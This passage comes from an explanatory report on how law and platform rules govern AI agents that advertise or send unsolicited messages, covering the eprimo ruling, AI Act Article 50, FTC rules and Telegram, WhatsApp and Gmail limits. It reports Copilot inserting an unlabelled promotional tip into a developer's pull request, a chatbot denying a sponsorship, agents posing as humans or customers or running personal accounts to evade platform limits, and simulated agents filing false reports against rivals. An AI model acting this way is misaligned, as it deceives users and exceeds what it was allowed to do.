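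The Court held that Article 13 applied anyway. The advertisements took up lines in a list meant for private messages and looked similar enough that a user might click on one by mistake. Like spam, they also made it harder to reach the emails people wanted to read. The Court distinguished them from banners and pop-ups, which appear outside the list. Article 13 applied even though the service chose the recipients at random, and whether or not the advertisements were numerous enough to be a real burden.

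The advertisements could still be lawful, but only if the service had clearly told users that advertisements would appear among their private emails and users had specifically consented to this. Neither the "Anzeige" label nor the fact that the service was free was enough. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled against eprimo in January 2022.

This reasoning extends well to a private group chat. Suppose one of ten friends adds an AI agent to plan a holiday, and the agent posts a message recommending a sponsored hotel. The message looks like the friends' own messages, appears among them and takes time to read. It is also a real message, unlike the advertisements in *eprimo*, so it fits the definition of email more easily. The principal's best defence would be that the group had asked for hotel suggestions, so the message was less of an unwanted interruption. That defence would fail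 if the agent brought up the hotel while the friends were discussing something else.

The eprimo ruling extends less readily to a public forum. Posts in a thread are addressed to everyone who reads them, unlike messages in a private inbox, so a court might treat a promotion there as ordinary public advertising. GitHub's tips fall between these cases. They were more likely to mislead readers than eprimo's advertisements, because they appeared inside a colleague's text without a visible label. But they were sentences on a shared page, not separate messages to individuals, and the Court has not decided whether Article 13 covers such additions. ChatGPT's labelled advertisements are closer to banners because they appear below its answers, though they too appear within a conversation.

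Consent is also harder to obtain in a group. In the holiday example, the friend who added the agent may have accepted its terms, but *eprimo* requires consent from the person who sees the advertisement, and the other nine have not given it. An opt-out rule has a similar problem, because if one member opts out, the agent has to either hide its promotions from that person or leave them out for everyone. The simplest way to comply would be to show sponsored suggestions only to members who have agreed to see them.

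## Laws on disclosing bots and advertising

Even when a sender is allowed to write to someone, some laws require bots to disclose that they aren't people, and others require advertisers to identify their messages as advertisements. Utah's law on mental health chatbots, in force since May 2025, requires both. Under the Utah Code (2025), such a chatbot may advertise a product in a conversation only if it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. A separate section, *Disclosure requirements* (Utah Code, 2025), requires the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before anyone starts using it, when a user returns after a week away, and whenever a user asks.

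A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI and then recommends a sponsor's sleeping pills without mentioning the sponsor would follow the rule on disclosing AI but break the rule on disclosing advertising. Most other laws contain only one of these rules.

### California's bot law

California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. According to the summary in a bill to amend it, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), someone breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

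1. They use a bot to communicate with a person in California online.
2. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. They do so to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
4. They want to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

The third element makes the law narrow. Suppose an agent poses as a freelancer called Anna and offers a $25 research brief that it can deliver. Its principal has hidden that Anna is an AI but can argue that the offer itself is accurate. A prosecutor would have a better case if Anna recommended a product and claimed to have used it for years.

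The law also depends on what the bot's user intended, a test that suits the scripted bots of 2019 better than today's agents. If an agent picks a human name without being told to, its user may not have intended to mislead anyone.

Anyone who clearly discloses that a bot is a bot is not liable under the law. The iLands agents that identified themselves as AI would probably be protected, if the law applies to them. The law defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or app, which fits a forum post much better than an email. It also defines a bot as an account on which people do almost nothing themselves. The flattering emails that Robin Sloan received came from accounts belonging to the agents' principals, so they probably fall outside this definition too.

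The amending bill, AB 410, would have removed the need to prove intent. Any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human would have had to disclose that it was a bot in its first message, answer truthfully when asked, and avoid misleading people about its identity. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee shelved it on August 29, 2025, and it was still there in July 2026. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

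Other states also have disclosure laws. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* lists broad chatbot laws in California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah. Washington's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers only companion chatbots, which are built to have humanlike relationships with their users. Federal law has no general disclosure rule, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the FTC Act often requires a company to disclose a chatbot if customers wouldn't expect one and its presence could affect what they buy.

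### What the EU requires of AI agents

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and doesn't depend on intent. It requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they are informed they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is a company or person that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. iLands is probably the provider of its agents, and the users who create them are not. This makes responsibility easier to assign than under the CAN-SPAM Act.

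The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published two weeks before the rule took effect, explain how the Commission interprets Article 50. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow them.

Under the guidelines, an AI can start the interaction, the exchange can consist of one message and one reply, and it can take place by email. An agent that writes to a stranger is therefore covered if it can respond to an answer. A program that puts sales pitches into contact forms and never reads the replies may not be covered, because the guidelines require that the system be capable of two-way exchange. This would be odd, since the recipient can't even ask who sent the pitch. Article 50 also doesn't cover background calls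 between AI systems, so it imposes no duty on a shopping server that returns a paid result to an agent.

The European Commission wants agents to disclose both that they are AIs and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, calls this "a decisively agentic reading" of the AI Act. The duty to disclose whom the agent is acting for is more vulnerable in court, because Article 50 itself only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to complain. Razzlo's email to the maker of DB Pro ended with "Sent by an AI agent on iLands", which identified the platform but not Razzlo's owner.

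The position of that line could also be a problem. The guidelines' example of a proper disclosure in an email is a label at the top. Article 50 doesn't specify a place, but it requires the information to be clear and to arrive by the first interaction at the latest. A reader who finds the label in the last line has already read a message that an earlier label could have let them skip.

The guidelines also cover messages that a person and an AI produce together. An AI's output needs no disclosure if a person has properly reviewed it and sends it as the main correspondent, but the mere possibility of human review isn't enough. If the people behind Sloan's emails had used an agent to write 500 of them, the agent would have had to identify itself unless they read each email and sent it themselves. Even at ten seconds per email, which is hardly enough for a proper review, the reading would take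 about 83 minutes and cost $42 at $30 an hour, compared with $5 for the computing. The exception thus brings back some of the cost that used to limit personal emails.

The Act also does not require a label on ordinary marketing just because someone drafted it with AI. Its labelling rule for published text covers matters of public interest, and the trade publication emailexpert notes that routine marketing copy generally doesn't concern such matters (*Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines with two weeks to run*, 2026).

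A provider that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. A company outside the EU is covered if people in the EU use its system's output, unless that use was incidental or unforeseeable. iLands would struggle to argue that such use was unforeseeable, because agents searching the public web would find Europeans.

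### Agents in conversations with several people

The European Commission's guidelines don't include group chats among their examples, but the Commission interprets "first interaction" separately for each person, so telling one member of a chat doesn't cover the rest. If one of ten friends adds an agent to plan a holiday, the other nine also need to learn that it is an AI when they first deal with it, and so does anyone who joins later.

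Article 50's duty for interactive systems protects people who interact with the AI, which may not include members who only read its hotel suggestions. A permanent "AI" badge beside the agent's name would avoid the question, because everyone would see it on every message. The guidelines recommend such badges for some settings but warn that people stop noticing disclosures they see too often. A badge also suits forums, where readers often arrive mid-thread from a search engine and would miss an introduction on the first page.

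Under the guidelines, a code-review chatbot needs no notice if it is available only to professional developers who can easily recognise its suggestions, because the interaction is then obvious. Much of Copilot's work on GitHub fits that description, but the tip in Zach Manson's pull request doesn't. A developer who knows that Copilot leaves comments still has no reason to suspect that it wrote part of a colleague's pull request description. The hidden marker in the page source wouldn't help, since markings that people can't perceive are not enough under the guidelines.

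The Act also requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in the content their systems produce and to provide a way to detect that content. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. If the marks survive copying and pasting, they could help forum moderators find AI-written posts. They wouldn't distinguish a promoter from an honest member who used a chatbot to improve their English, because they show that an AI produced the text, not whether it is an advertisement.

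### Hidden advertising in US law

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. In a 2015 policy statement, the FTC applied this prohibition to advertisements that look like something else, such as a news story or an independent review. An advertisement can be deceptive even if every statement about the product is true, because readers trust an independent writer more than a seller. In 2016, for example, the retailer Lord & Taylor settled charges that it had paid for an article in an online fashion magazine and for Instagram posts by 50 fashion influencers without making sure that readers would know it had paid for them.

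The FTC's guides on endorsements apply the same reasoning to recommendations. Someone who recommends a product has to disclose any connection with the seller that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the recommendation. The connection can be a payment, a free product or a commission. The guides show what the FTC considers deceptive, but they aren't binding in themselves.

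This covers the affiliate link on the $140 air purifier fairly well. A shopper would want to know that the operator of the shopping server earns $5.60 from the sale. It is less clear who would be responsible if the operator disclosed the commission in the data and the agent left it out of its answer. The FTC judges an advertisement by what consumers see, so a label that only the model reads probably doesn't count as disclosure. But the operator who earned the commission didn't write the answer, which came from another company's agent.

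The law is clearest on invented customers. A 2024 FTC rule bans reviews and testimonials by people who don't exist, including those an AI wrote. If an agent posts in a supplement forum as a satisfied customer, a principal who knew about it risks a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, the same maximum as for an unlawful commercial email. The rule applies even if the supplement works and the post describes it accurately.

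### Hidden advertising in EU law

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users when something is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main reasons they are seeing it. Platforms must also let users declare that their own posts are commercial. An honest seller in a forum can use this option, but a promoter who poses as a customer will not.

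Article 26 of the Digital Services Act does not cover many of these practices. It applies to online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public, so it fits Reddit much better than a private group chat or a chatbot's answer to one person. Small companies are generally exempt, as many community forums would be. A promotion counts as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to display it. GitHub wrote its own tips, and no evidence has emerged that Raycast paid for them, so on the known facts the tips weren't advertisements under the Act.

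The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats hiding the commercial purpose of a message as misleading if this could change what a consumer decides, whether or not a third party has paid. Its blacklist also bans some practices without proof of their effect, including undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content, search results that conceal payment for a higher place, and sellers posing as consumers. A chatbot that put a sponsor's product first when answering a shopping question might break the rule on search results, depending on whether courts treat the question as a search query.

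Payment doesn't have to be in cash. In a 2021 case between two German clothing retailers, both called Peek & Cloppenburg, the EU's Court of Justice held that free images for a magazine article could count as payment if they were clearly linked to the promotion. A general partnership like the one between GitHub and Raycast probably wouldn't count as payment without a link to the tips.

The directive protects only consumers, so it does little for a developer at work or a journalist offered research. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 partly fills this gap. It requires commercial communications that form part of an online service to be recognisable as commercial, and the person behind them to be identifiable, even when the recipient is a business.

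### When manipulation is illegal under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of manipulation. The manipulation ban covers a chatbot that secretly favours a sponsor only if the chatbot uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

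The chatbot that persuaded 61.2% of readers to choose a sponsored book could meet all of these conditions except the last. It played down the other books, and most readers didn't notice, but the worst harm was a disappointing e-book. A more expensive flight might cost a customer $300, and it is doubtful whether even that is enough harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

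Article 5 more plausibly applies to payday loans. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. A chatbot that inferred from a conversation that someone was short of money, and used this to steer them into a ruinous loan, could well be banned. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum under Article 50.

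The threshold leaves a gap for small losses spread across many people. A promotion that costs each of 100,000 people $5 takes half a million dollars in total, but no individual suffers much. Article 5 mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try adding the losses together. But consumer law has no such threshold, and it suits small overcharges better than a ban with such high fines. Obeying Article 50 is no defence under Article 5 or consumer law. The European Commission stresses in its guidelines that disclosing an AI doesn't make its use lawful.

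### Bills on advertising in chatbots

The Commission plans to update EU consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act, meant to address manipulative design, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so new duties are unlikely to apply for some years.

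In the United States, the most relevant bill is the AI Advertising Disclosure Act, which Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in late August 2026. His office's announcement, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), cites a study in which almost all models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. PolicySoup's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 10146, with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

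The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would require much more than a "Sponsored" label. Chatbot operators would have to disclose any affiliate links in an answer and any commercial deals that influence a ranking or exclude a competitor. The disclosure would have to be visible without scrolling and name the type of relationship. Operators couldn't instruct a chatbot to deny such a relationship when a user asks, as the chatbot in Tang and colleagues' experiment did to one participant. People harmed by a violation could sue for up to $1,000, or for their actual loss if that is greater, and courts could award up to three times as much for deliberate violations.

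One clause particularly relevant to shared conversations would require the disclosure to stay with a conversation when someone saves, exports or shares it. If a user shared a chatbot's hotel recommendation with nine friends through the chatbot's own sharing function, the friends would see the label too. It is less clear whether an agent's own post in a group chat would count as sharing, and a user could still copy the recommendation without the label.

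The rule on affiliate links would also give chatbot companies a reason to examine what their tools return. A company would be responsible for a link in its chatbot's answer even if the operator of a shopping server had added the affiliate code. The company might not recognise the link, since nearly two-thirds of the ad links that Pouryousef and colleagues found hid their destination. A cautious company would stop using servers that don't declare their commissions.

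The bill has large gaps, though. It covers only consumer tools with more than 50,000 monthly users, so a promoter's private agent would be exempt. It also defines sponsored content as the result of a deal with a third party, which excludes a company's promotion of its own products.

Other proposals concentrate on children. The CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would ban targeted advertising to minors, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). States are more active than Congress, and Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, with a column for restrictions on advertising. Utah has such a restriction for mental health chatbots, which can't use what people type to choose which products to advertise to them, according to the National Law Review. This protects users' privacy in a way that a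 label can't, because a label would only tell them that an advertisement was based on what they typed.

### Disclosure in the iLands and Copilot cases

The table shows how each rule would apply to an iLands sales email and to the Raycast tip, as Manson describes it, if the recipients lived where that rule is in force.

| Rule | iLands sales email | Copilot's tip |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Safe if the AI label is clear, and email may not be covered | Manson's account isn't a bot |
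| AI Act, Article 50 | Needs a clear AI label and, under the guidelines, the principal's name | Unclear, because readers may not be interacting with Copilot |
| FTC Act | The sales purpose is plain | Possibly deceptive, if a colleague's apparent recommendation would affect readers' choices |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Doesn't cover email | No known payment |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The sales purpose is plain | Readers at work aren't consumers |
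| AI Advertising Disclosure Act (bill) | No third-party sponsor | No known third-party deal |

iLands would need only small changes to comply with all of these rules, and its emails would be nearly as unwelcome as before. Jeff Sebo knew that AI agents were writing to him and that most of them wanted money. What bothered recipients was the number of emails and the time they took, and a truthful label doesn't reduce the number directly.

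Disclosure can reduce the time recipients lose to solicitations. If every subject line had included "AI agent offering paid work", Sebo might have deleted each of his 40 emails in two seconds, losing 80 seconds in total instead of 20 minutes. A filter for those words would have saved him the 80 seconds too.

A label can also make some campaigns unprofitable. At one cent per email and $25 profit per sale, an agent that sells to one recipient in 2,000 makes a small profit. If the label halves its sales to one in 4,000, the agent falls below the break-even rate of one in 2,500, and its principal has a reason to stop. An agent that sells to one in 1,000 would still make money after the same drop, so the label would end the campaigns that interest the fewest people.

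Both effects give senders a reason to omit the label, but a legal duty to include it makes omitting it risky. Filters can then rely on labels from companies that regulators can identify and fine, but not on labels from anonymous spammers.

In the Copilot case, readers needed to know that the recommendation came from GitHub and not from Manson. An AI label would have added little, because developers already knew that Copilot was an AI, and a "Sponsored" label would have been false as far as anyone knows. A visible line such as "Tip from GitHub, added by Copilot" would have protected Manson's reputation and let readers judge the advice accordingly, but none of the rules in the table clearly requires one. Such a line also wouldn't have given Copilot permission to add the tip, and Manson would still have had an advertisement in his work document.

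Disclosure works best when a reader's decision depends on the hidden fact. Someone who learns that an apparently happy customer is an AI can ignore the testimonial, and someone who learns of a commission can look for a second opinion. But readers must first notice the disclosure, and only about half of the participants did in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. Even a reader who notices it may not learn enough. A shopper who saw a label on the $140 purifier would learn of the operator's commission, but not that an equally good $110 model was further down the list.

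## Platform rules on automated senders

Messaging and email companies can enforce some rules without a court, because their software controls which messages get delivered. Separate rules cover joining a conversation, reading it, starting one, posting in it, and sending messages in bulk. Permission for one of these acts doesn't cover the others. Copilot, for instance, had permission to edit Zach Manson's pull request but not to advertise there.

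### Telegram bots can't write first

On Telegram, a messaging app, a bot is an account that a program runs through an official interface. Bots "can't start conversations with users", according to Telegram's introduction for developers, so a person has to write to the bot first or add it to a group. An iLands agent running as a Telegram bot could not have pitched its services to Jeff Sebo until he contacted it.

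People have less protection after they first contact a bot. A bot may later message someone who once asked it a question, and Telegram mentions "newsletter-style bots" that send messages without a prompt. Telegram's developer terms prohibit bots from spamming users with unsolicited messages, and Telegram can remove a bot that does this and close its developer's account.

In groups, bots start in "privacy mode", which lets them receive commands and replies meant for them but not the rest of the conversation. A group can lift the restriction by making the bot an administrator, and developers can switch it off, though members can see the setting in the member list. Privacy mode doesn't restrict posting, so a bot could still post an advertisement every morning. It does make tailored promotion harder, because the bot can't, for example, wait for someone to mention a trip to Lisbon and then recommend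 a sponsored hotel there.

One member can also mention a "guest bot" by name to call it into a chat it hasn't joined. The bot receives that message, plus any message the member was replying to, and can post one answer, which everyone in the chat sees. Telegram also lets bots post group replies that only one member can see. A bot could use these to show a sponsored suggestion only to the person who asked, but Telegram leaves that choice to developers.

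On Telegram, bots can message each other privately only if both have bot-to-bot communication switched on, so a developer can refuse such messages in advance. Telegram still sells ads itself and pays developers half the revenue from those that appear in chats with their bots.

### What businesses can send on WhatsApp

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, lets businesses write first, but only to people who have shared their number or username and agreed to receive messages. Under Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* (2026), each business chooses how to collect this consent, and Meta may review the method afterwards. The consent doesn't have to mention WhatsApp, according to Meta's *Get opt-in for WhatsApp* (2025).

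The first message must use a template that Meta has approved, so an agent can't freely write a different pitch for each person the way the agents that wrote to Robin Sloan did. If the person answers, the business has 24 hours to reply in its own words, and each new message from the person restarts the 24 hours. Software can write the replies as long as customers have a clear way to get further help, such as a human agent, a phone number or a support form.

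Meta also limits how many people a business can contact outside that 24-hour window. A new business can reach 250 people a day, and the limit can rise to 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000 before it is removed. Meta's *Messaging Limits* (2026) states that the later increases are automatic if a business sends high-quality messages and has used at least half its current limit in the past week. The second condition encourages businesses to send more. Quality ratings discourage this, because WhatsApp lowers them when people block or report a business, and can pause unpopular templates (WhatsApp, 2026).

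Meta may also cap the marketing messages one person receives from businesses, depending on how many that person has been reading and how full their inbox is. A cap like this could have helped with Sebo's 40 emails. But it doesn't apply in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK, Japan or South Korea, according to Meta's *Per-user marketing template message limits* (2026). WhatsApp delivers no marketing templates to US numbers.

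Since January 15, 2026, Meta has barred general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT from the business platform, except where the law requires it to admit them. Companies that use AI to answer their own customers can stay, 9to5Mac reported when Meta announced the change.

### Whether strict rules favour the platform's own assistant

The ban left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. Critics of strict bot rules can cite this as evidence that a platform may use such rules to shut out competitors.

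Italy's competition authority acted on that concern by imposing interim measures, which also restrict changes that would make Meta AI more prominent on WhatsApp at competitors' expense, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. Meta readmitted rivals in March for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. In June it ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until June 2029 at the latest. It rests on a preliminary finding that Meta had abused a dominant position, so the Commission could still decide in Meta's favour.

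Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for the changes (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach" that would let some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The Commission rejected Meta's earlier argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

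Meta's complaint about free use was weak in June because Meta apparently wasn't charging ordinary businesses for replies to customers then. Meta resumed those charges on October 1, so the complaint is more reasonable now. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists where rival assistants can operate: free of charge in the European Economic Area and Türkiye, and for a fee in Brazil.

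Supporters of strict rules can reply that a platform can restrict what bots do without restricting who makes them. The messages in this dispute answered people who had written within the past 24 hours, so admitting rival assistants on those terms adds no unsolicited messages. Telegram advertises itself as the only platform where "all AI models can compete freely", but its bots can't start conversations with users.

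This reply is persuasive. It also shows that the WhatsApp ban would be a poor defence against spam, since it excluded assistants that were answering their users but let businesses keep sending marketing templates. But even a rule about conduct favours the platform if it exempts the platform's own assistant. Meta AI has replied uninvited in Facebook groups, which is a good reason to apply such rules to that assistant too.

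### How Gmail and Yahoo treat bulk senders

Anyone can email a stranger, but email providers can reject messages or send them to spam. Google has extra requirements for bulk senders, meaning those that send close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender that reaches this level once keeps the status permanently, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

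Bulk senders have to authenticate their email in three ways. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the servers that can send its email. With DKIM, the sender attaches a cryptographic signature. With DMARC, the domain's owner tells receiving servers what to do with messages that fail these checks. The domain in the "from" line must also match the domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Authentication lets Google hold the right domain responsible for complaints, but it doesn't show that anybody wants the email.

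Google also requires marketing emails to have a one-click unsubscribe option, and it wants senders to act on requests within 48 hours. One click removes a person only from that message's mailing list, so a recipient might have to click once per agent if a company gave each agent a separate list. iLands lets recipients refuse all its agents' emails, which is more than Google requires.

Bulk senders should keep the share of emails that people report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For 5,000 emails that all reach inboxes, those thresholds are 5 and 15 complaints. At the earlier break-even rate of one sale in 2,500, the same emails would produce two sales, so a few complaints can threaten a campaign that barely breaks even. Most people delete unwanted emails without reporting them, so the spam rate doesn't include the time they lose.

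Google may reject email that fails authentication or send it to the spam folder. It doesn't automatically reject email that lacks an unsubscribe option, but the sender loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. Senders who receive too many complaints also lose that help, and their later emails are less likely to reach inboxes. Google began enforcing its requirements more strictly in November 2025.

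Google and Yahoo introduced requirements for bulk senders in February 2024, covering authentication, unsubscribing and complaints, according to the industry checklist *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*. Microsoft followed in May 2025.

### A thousand agents on one domain

Google adds up all the messages a domain sends to personal Gmail accounts when deciding whether to apply its bulk-sender requirements. If 1,000 agents share a domain and each sends five such emails a day, Google counts 5,000 and applies the requirements to the whole group. A daily limit of 100 emails per sending account wouldn't affect these agents, and would let them send 100,000 between them. Even a limit of five wouldn't cap the total, since the operator could create another 1,000 agents and send 10,000.

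Complaint rates are also more informative for a domain than for an account. If 15 recipients each report a different agent, those 15 agents have complaint rates of 20% and the other 985 have rates of zero. Five emails per agent are too few for either rate to mean much. The domain's rate is 0.3%, the level that Google tells senders never to reach.

WhatsApp made a similar change in October 2025, when it began counting all of a business's phone numbers together, according to SMSGatewayHub's *WhatsApp Business API Sending Limits (2025 Update)* (2025). If the 1,000 agents were phone numbers belonging to one new business, they could contact only 250 people a day between them.

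Counting by domain would still miss many emails from agents. If each of iLands' 77,508 agents sent one email a month, the total would be about 2,600 a day, well below Google's threshold. An operator could also stay under the threshold by dividing the 1,000 agents among 50 domains, each sending 100 emails a day. At an assumed $10 a year per domain, that would add only about 0.03 cents to the cost of each email. Google's requirements also don't cover email to Google Workspace accounts, which organisations use, so they would do little for professors and journalists who receive pitches at work.

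### Agents that use a person's account

Most of these rules depend on the platform recognising an automated or commercial sender. An agent that logs in as its principal looks like a person, so it can avoid most of them.

| Rule | Act it controls | How the platform enforces it | If the agent uses a person's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram bots can't write first | Starting a conversation | Software prevents it | The agent can write first |
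| Telegram's privacy mode | Reading a group | Software withholds messages | The agent can read what the person can |
| WhatsApp's opt-in rule | Starting a conversation | Reviews, complaints and loss of access | The business policy doesn't cover a personal account |
| WhatsApp's templates and 24-hour window | Starting a conversation and posting | Meta approves templates in advance | The agent needs no template |
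| WhatsApp's business and recipient limits | Volume | Software stops further messages | The business limits don't count its messages |
| WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose assistants | Joining | Meta denies access | The assistant appears to be the person |
| Gmail's bulk-sender requirements | Volume and format | Rejection, spam folder or loss of support | Five emails a day stay far below the threshold |

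Telegram lets an account owner connect a bot to a personal account, choose which chats it can access and have it reply on the owner's behalf. The bot can reply only in chats where the other person has written in the past 24 hours, and it must not hide its activity from the owner. The terms for these bots do not require anyone to tell the other person that a bot is replying.

An agent that runs the account through its own Telegram app can avoid those limits. Telegram has separate terms for such apps, and its *Terms of Service* also ban spam from personal accounts, but someone has to detect or report it. Discord, a group-chat service, labels official bots beside their names. It has for years banned "self-bots", which are ordinary accounts run by software. Such a ban makes clear that self-bots break the rules, but it doesn't make them easy to spot. Strict volume limits wouldn't help much either,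 because a person might well send five emails a day.

### When competing agents report each other

Reports from users help Gmail and WhatsApp find unwanted senders. Most users have little to gain from a false report, but agents that compete for customers may have more. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* with three simulations, one of them a social network where 16 to 64 agents advertised products. In each of 15 rounds, the agents wrote posts and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites. The agents had to follow rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards, including a ban on deceptive claims, and could report competitors that broke them. An agent that lost its place in the simulation earned nothing from then on.

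Half the agents were "bad". The researchers trained some of these on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, and told others to win at all costs. Some of those told to win also received hints or direct orders to misuse reports.

At first, a single report was enough to get its target removed. The specially trained bad agents filed many false reports, although nobody had taught them to, and good advertisers were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. The researchers then tried four other ways to handle reports. In the table, a score of 1 means the method separated rule-breakers from rule-followers no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

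| What happens after a report | Trained on bad advice and code | Told to win | Given hints about false reports | Told to file false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is out | 1.33 | 1.97 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| A small AI model checks the report first | 1.89 | 3.38 | 1.89 | 1.34 |
| The model checks, and a false reporter is out | 1.95 | 1.73 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| The reporter's record determines the report's weight | 2.30 | 3.26 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
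| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.94 |

Removing false reporters worked best against agents told to lie, but it also punished good agents for honest mistakes. The last method was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 tests across the three simulations.

The simpler reputation method calculates each agent's reputation from its number of accurate reports, *v*, and false reports, *f*:

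reputation = (2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts at 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. An agent with ten accurate and ten false reports still has 12 ÷ 23, or 0.52, so it can partly make up for lies with honest reports. The last method replaces *f* with *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), which counts each false report more heavily than the one before. If *k* is 3, the same agent falls to 12 ÷ 178, or 0.07, and the platform largely ignores its reports.

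These results may not carry over to real platforms. The users were language models, half the agents were bad by design, and another model decided who had broken the rules. An advertiser might also learn to fool the model that checks reports, and the researchers didn't test for this. The rules prohibited deceptive advertisements but not unwanted ones, so an agent could flood the site with honest promotions and still count as good.

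The simulations also kept the same agents throughout, so none could return under a new name. On a real platform, an agent with a reputation of 0.07 could open a new account and start again at 0.67. Growing penalties would deter it only if the platform could recognise the returning agent or make new accounts expensive.

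## Deposits, identity and consent in agent messaging protocols

Penalties deter spammers only if they can't easily return under a new name. Rosenberg and Jennings (2008), who worked at the network company Cisco, repeatedly met this problem when they reviewed ways to stop spam in internet calls and instant messages. Their review, *The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) and Spam* (RFC 5039), covers SIP, a standard for setting up those calls and messages. They wanted designers to act early because they thought email would have far less spam if its defences had been in place everywhere before the problem spread.

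They expected spam because sending had become cheap. By their figures, a ten-second recorded sales call cost a quarter of a cent over a leased phone line and about 0.0006 cents over home broadband, roughly 400 times less. They put the gap at about 10,000 times, apparently because they mixed up dollars and cents. They considered thirteen remedies, most of them from email.

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
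|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Software looks for signs of spam | A person answers a live call before the pitch begins |
| Blocklists | Recipients refuse known spammers | New addresses cost almost nothing |
| Allowlists | Recipients accept only known senders | Strangers can't get through |
| Consent requests | A stranger asks permission first | The request can contain an advertisement |
| Reputation | Users rate senders | Groups can praise themselves or threaten others |
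| Disguised addresses | People write "user at example dot com" | Other public lists may reveal the address |
| Limited-use addresses | Each contact gets a different address | Friends need the new address after a change |
| Captchas | The sender solves a puzzle meant for humans | Hired workers solve them for half a cent each |
| Computational puzzles | The sender's computer does extra work | Spammers use fast or hijacked machines |
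| Payments at risk | The sender leaves a deposit | Poor senders can't pay, and recipients may keep the money |
| Legal action | Countries ban spam | Spammers can work from abroad |
| Circles of trust | Providers fine members whose users spam | It may fail in large groups |
| Central providers | A few companies charge for every message | It brings back the monopolies SIP was meant to avoid |

Language models have weakened some of these further. An agent can read "user at example dot com" as easily as a person can, and the agent that thanked Rob Pike found his address where few people would think to look.

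Rosenberg and Jennings recommended that networks verify who is sending, let people keep lists of senders they accept, and give strangers some way onto those lists. They call this last task the "introduction problem", and it is the hardest part because a rule that lets in a long-lost friend can also let in a salesperson.

Instant messaging services already asked users to approve each new contact. But a spammer can put the pitch in the request itself, for example by choosing the name "please-buy-my-product". Rosenberg and Jennings suggested letting a stranger send one message of up to 200 words, but admitted that this might be all a spammer needs.

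### Paying with computing time

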